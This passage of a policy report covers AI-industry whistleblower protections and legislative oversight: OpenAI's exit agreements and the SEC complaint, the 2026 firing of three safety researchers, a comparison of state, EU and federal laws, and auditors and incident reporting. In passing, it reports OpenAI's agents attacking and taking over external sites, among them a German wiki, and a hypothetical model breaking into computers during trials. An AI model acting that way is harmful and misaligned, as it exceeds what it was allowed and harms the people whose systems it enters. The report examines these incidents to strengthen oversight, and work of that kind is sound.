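The following month, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They said the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the ban on disparagement made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also said staff had to give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers, which can reach 30% of the money it collects.

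This complaint is easier to test than most accusations against AI developers, because anyone who has the agreements can compare them with an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede people who want to contact the agency about possible violations. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy and technology company Monolith Resources, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI responded to the complaint by saying that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC doesn't seem to have announced any action on the complaint, so its merits remain undecided.

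Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had also received the complaint. On 1 August 2024 he asked Sam Altman for copies of OpenAI's current agreements so he could check the changes himself. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities. Any such requests would suggest that staff thought they needed permission. Neither Grassley nor OpenAI seems to have published the answers.

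OpenAI had already released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, and said it would not cancel vested equity. It later published its policy on raising concerns. These steps largely meet the letter's first demand but only part of the second, because a company hotline doesn't connect employees to an independent organisation.

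### The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

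A week later, the three posted on X a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also urged the company to keep its promises to let outside safety monitors in and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

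OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't specify what the three had shared. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, but gave him no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

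Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Many people who work on security use this setting routinely, though it may look like an attempt to hide something. The setting may also have deleted messages that would have cleared the researchers.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three after an investigation, or that their work involved contact with outsiders. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also say in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Part of the dispute may be about whether the edited material was still sensitive. For example, a researcher might think a diagram is harmless without the server names, while a security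 team that had just dealt with a break-in might disagree.

OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. A committee could ask for the investigation's findings in confidence and compare them with the copies that METR and Greenblatt may still have. It should also ask how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material but hadn't pressed the company on safety. If those employees got a warning, the evidence of retaliation would be much stronger.

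The three didn't accuse OpenAI of misleading officials. But Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, and the company pointed Congress to the resulting study when answering questions about the incident. If employees now hesitate to talk to outside investigators, Congress will get poorer studies, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings.

### What the laws protect

| | Who | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
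|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and general labor law | Employees, but not contractors; only risk staff for dangers that break no law | Violations of law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, staff who can investigate; other agencies for violations | Lawsuit, court orders, attorney's fees |
| EU whistleblower rules | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or an authority, including the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Set by national law; the employer must justify its action |
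| New York labor law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies, including legislators and their staff | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses, or a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, the Justice Department, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

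Under SB 53, every employee can report a violation of the law, but only "covered employees" can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition is ambiguous, so an engineer who finds a problem outside her own job may not know whether it includes her. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, although developers often use outside specialists to look for dangerous abilities.

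Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. As Tech Policy Press describes, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses. This creates a dated record that a warning reached executives, which could matter in a later dispute about what they knew.

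The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Somebody who reports to an authority and sees no action within three months, or six in some cases, may go public. An imminent danger can justify going public sooner, but not if it breaches no rule. A San Francisco employee may also have trouble using European law against an employer in California.

The proposed federal law has a lower threshold than SB 53, which requires a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The Sayidali and colleagues article gives the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident and told the government. She might have met the federal test of a "substantial and specific" danger, but she would have struggled to meet California's, because the break-in killed nobody. Under the federal proposal, a whistleblower who suffered retaliation could complain to the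 Labor Department and then go to federal court, and couldn't sign these rights away in an employment contract, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

Congress hasn't passed the bill, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defense bill was still pending on 17 November, when Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that other senators also hoped to use it to pass online safety legislation. If the amendment fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill when the new Congress meets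 in January 2027.

### Two test cases

None of these laws would clearly have protected the three researchers for talking to METR or Redwood, because none lists private research groups among the recipients it covers. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that no law he knew of covered such disclosures, and that probably none should. He has a point, since a company can't keep secrets if any employee may send them to any group that calls itself a safety organisation. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also warned their managers about a danger the law covers, and could show that the warning contributed to their firing. In California, OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

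Lawmakers could answer Bullock's objection by protecting only disclosures made to evaluators that the state has certified and bound to confidentiality. California is well placed to do this because in September 2026 it enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

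For the second case, suppose an engineer at Larkfield took part in the trials in which an unreleased model broke into computers. She later hears that the policy director told two state senate aides that no Larkfield model could do this. She doesn't think the model is about to hurt anyone, and knows only that a lobbyist misled the aides.

In California she is probably protected, because a false statement about autonomous hacking would probably violate SB 53. But SB 53 protects her only if she reports to someone on its list, and legislative aides, the obvious choice, aren't on it. The state's general whistleblower law does protect people who testify to a public body that is holding an inquiry. An aide who gets a call from her should therefore ask the committee to open an inquiry and invite her to testify before she goes into detail.

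If the director had lied about jobs instead, SB 53 wouldn't apply. California's separate ban on lobbyists deceiving officials might still make the lie illegal, in which case the general law would protect an insider who reported it to the Fair Political Practices Commission. In Washington, the same lie in an informal meeting probably wouldn't break any law, so reporting it would be risky.

| | Researchers who talked to outside safety groups | Engineer who reports a lie about hacking | Engineer who reports a lie about jobs |
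|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Probably, if she tells the attorney general or a manager | Perhaps, if the speaker was a lobbyist |
| EU | No | Only if the lie breached the AI Act, for example in a formal answer to the Commission | No |
| New York | No | Probably, from 1 January 2027, even if she tells an aide | Probably not |
| Proposed federal law | No | The danger, perhaps; the lie, only if it broke federal law | Probably not |

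Under the federal bill, the engineer could safely tell Congress that the model was a serious danger to the public, as long as she believed it. She would not necessarily be protected if she told Congress that a lobbyist had lied to it about the model. Congress could fix this by also protecting reports of materially false statements about AI made to federal officials or legislative aides.

### What agencies learn from public comments

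Officials can also get evidence from public comments, without waiting for an insider. Tran and colleagues measured this evidence in their November 2026 study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They began with 13,698 comments to ten agencies, in AI proceedings that had led to a government response. They removed attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. About a fifth of the comments remained.

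The researchers used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against documents they had marked by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the kind, and about a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Of the six types of commenter, only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

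The kinds of sources cited also differed. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited no more research than businesses but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal case. An official who reads only a company's own comment could miss much of the industry's argument.

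The title refers to a distinction drawn by the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "honest broker" widens an official's range of choices, while an "issue advocate" narrows it. The researchers classify civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited every kind of source more often than businesses did. That is too generous, because a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support the same conclusion. The study didn't record which policies a comment supported, so it can't distinguish a broad review from well-sourced advocacy.

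Over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them made 55% of these citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, while businesses' own work made up 16% of theirs. These results don't support the claim in the study's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. However, 64% of the in-house research that businesses cited hadn't yet been peer reviewed, a higher share than for universities or civil society.

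These results give agencies a reason to seek comments from universities and to ask businesses for the evidence behind their claims. They are less useful for judging AI developers, because the business group includes every kind of company that commented.

### Staff, testing institutes and auditors

A legislature also needs people who can judge the evidence it gets. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified information, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. He concluded that a near-perfect shield was too unlikely to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused after outside reviewers supported Carter's work.

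The office's budget was about $22 million when it closed, or nearly $50 million in today's money. That is a little over a third of what Washington lobbyists earned from AI-related work in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019, but members still rely heavily on their own small staffs.

In-house experts could have checked most claims about SB 1047 in an afternoon, such as the claim that the bill covered anyone who modified a large model, but they couldn't have discovered what an unreleased model did in a test. Experts may also be harder for either party to dismiss if they work for the whole legislature. According to research that Tran and colleagues cite, committees and think tanks aligned with different parties mostly rely on different scientific papers, and only 5% of the papers were cited by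 both sides.

Some congressional offices use fellows paid by outside organizations. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no say in choosing or placing them. Politico had earlier reported on fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose main funder, Open Philanthropy, was close to people at Anthropic. Critics said these fellows drew lawmakers' attention toward catastrophic risks, and Horizon denied telling fellows what to think. Neither arrangement shows that anyone misled a senator. But a fellow who hopes to work for a funder later has a reason to favor it, so offices should disclose who pays their fellows and keep them off bills that directly affect the funder.

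Government testing institutes have the equipment and specialists that legislatures lack. Britain committed an initial £100 million to its institute in 2023, while Congress gave the American one up to $10 million for 2024. Both have relied mainly on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. In April 2024, Politico found that several leading developers hadn't yet given the British institute the early access it expected, though it later tested several models before release. The EU's AI Office has stronger formal powers. It can demand access to a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. An institute could have discovered that Larkfield's claim was false by testing the unreleased model, but the test wouldn't have shown what the policy director knew.

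Auditors can examine a company's conduct as well as its models. METR and Redwood did this after the Hugging Face incident and corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked. But OpenAI gave them only six days, and critics complained about the limited time and access, Nolan reports. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and Altman promised to match this. Later that month, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised independent external auditors and a committee to review their findings, according to Lau and colleagues.

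Those promises are voluntary. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). But in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two other AI safety bills through the Senate. An auditor also has a reason to please a company that can replace it. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by having a regulator assign the auditor and pay it from a fee on developers. They should let the auditor talk to officials and interview staff without a manager present.

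Incident reports are the easiest source of independent information to obtain, although they still come from the company. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The office will publish annual summaries from 2027. Because these will be anonymised, a legislator will have trouble using them to check a particular company's statement, and should ask for confidential access to the original reports.

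A company can also fail to report an incident, or decide that it doesn't qualify for reporting. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but the public found out only when independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. Nolan reports that in the week of the firings, OpenAI told more than 100 outside organisations about activity by misbehaving agents, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent it an investigative subpoena. Bonta can demand records that the company would rather not share, but he first has to know which ones to ask for. An employee who can safely talk to his office could tell him.
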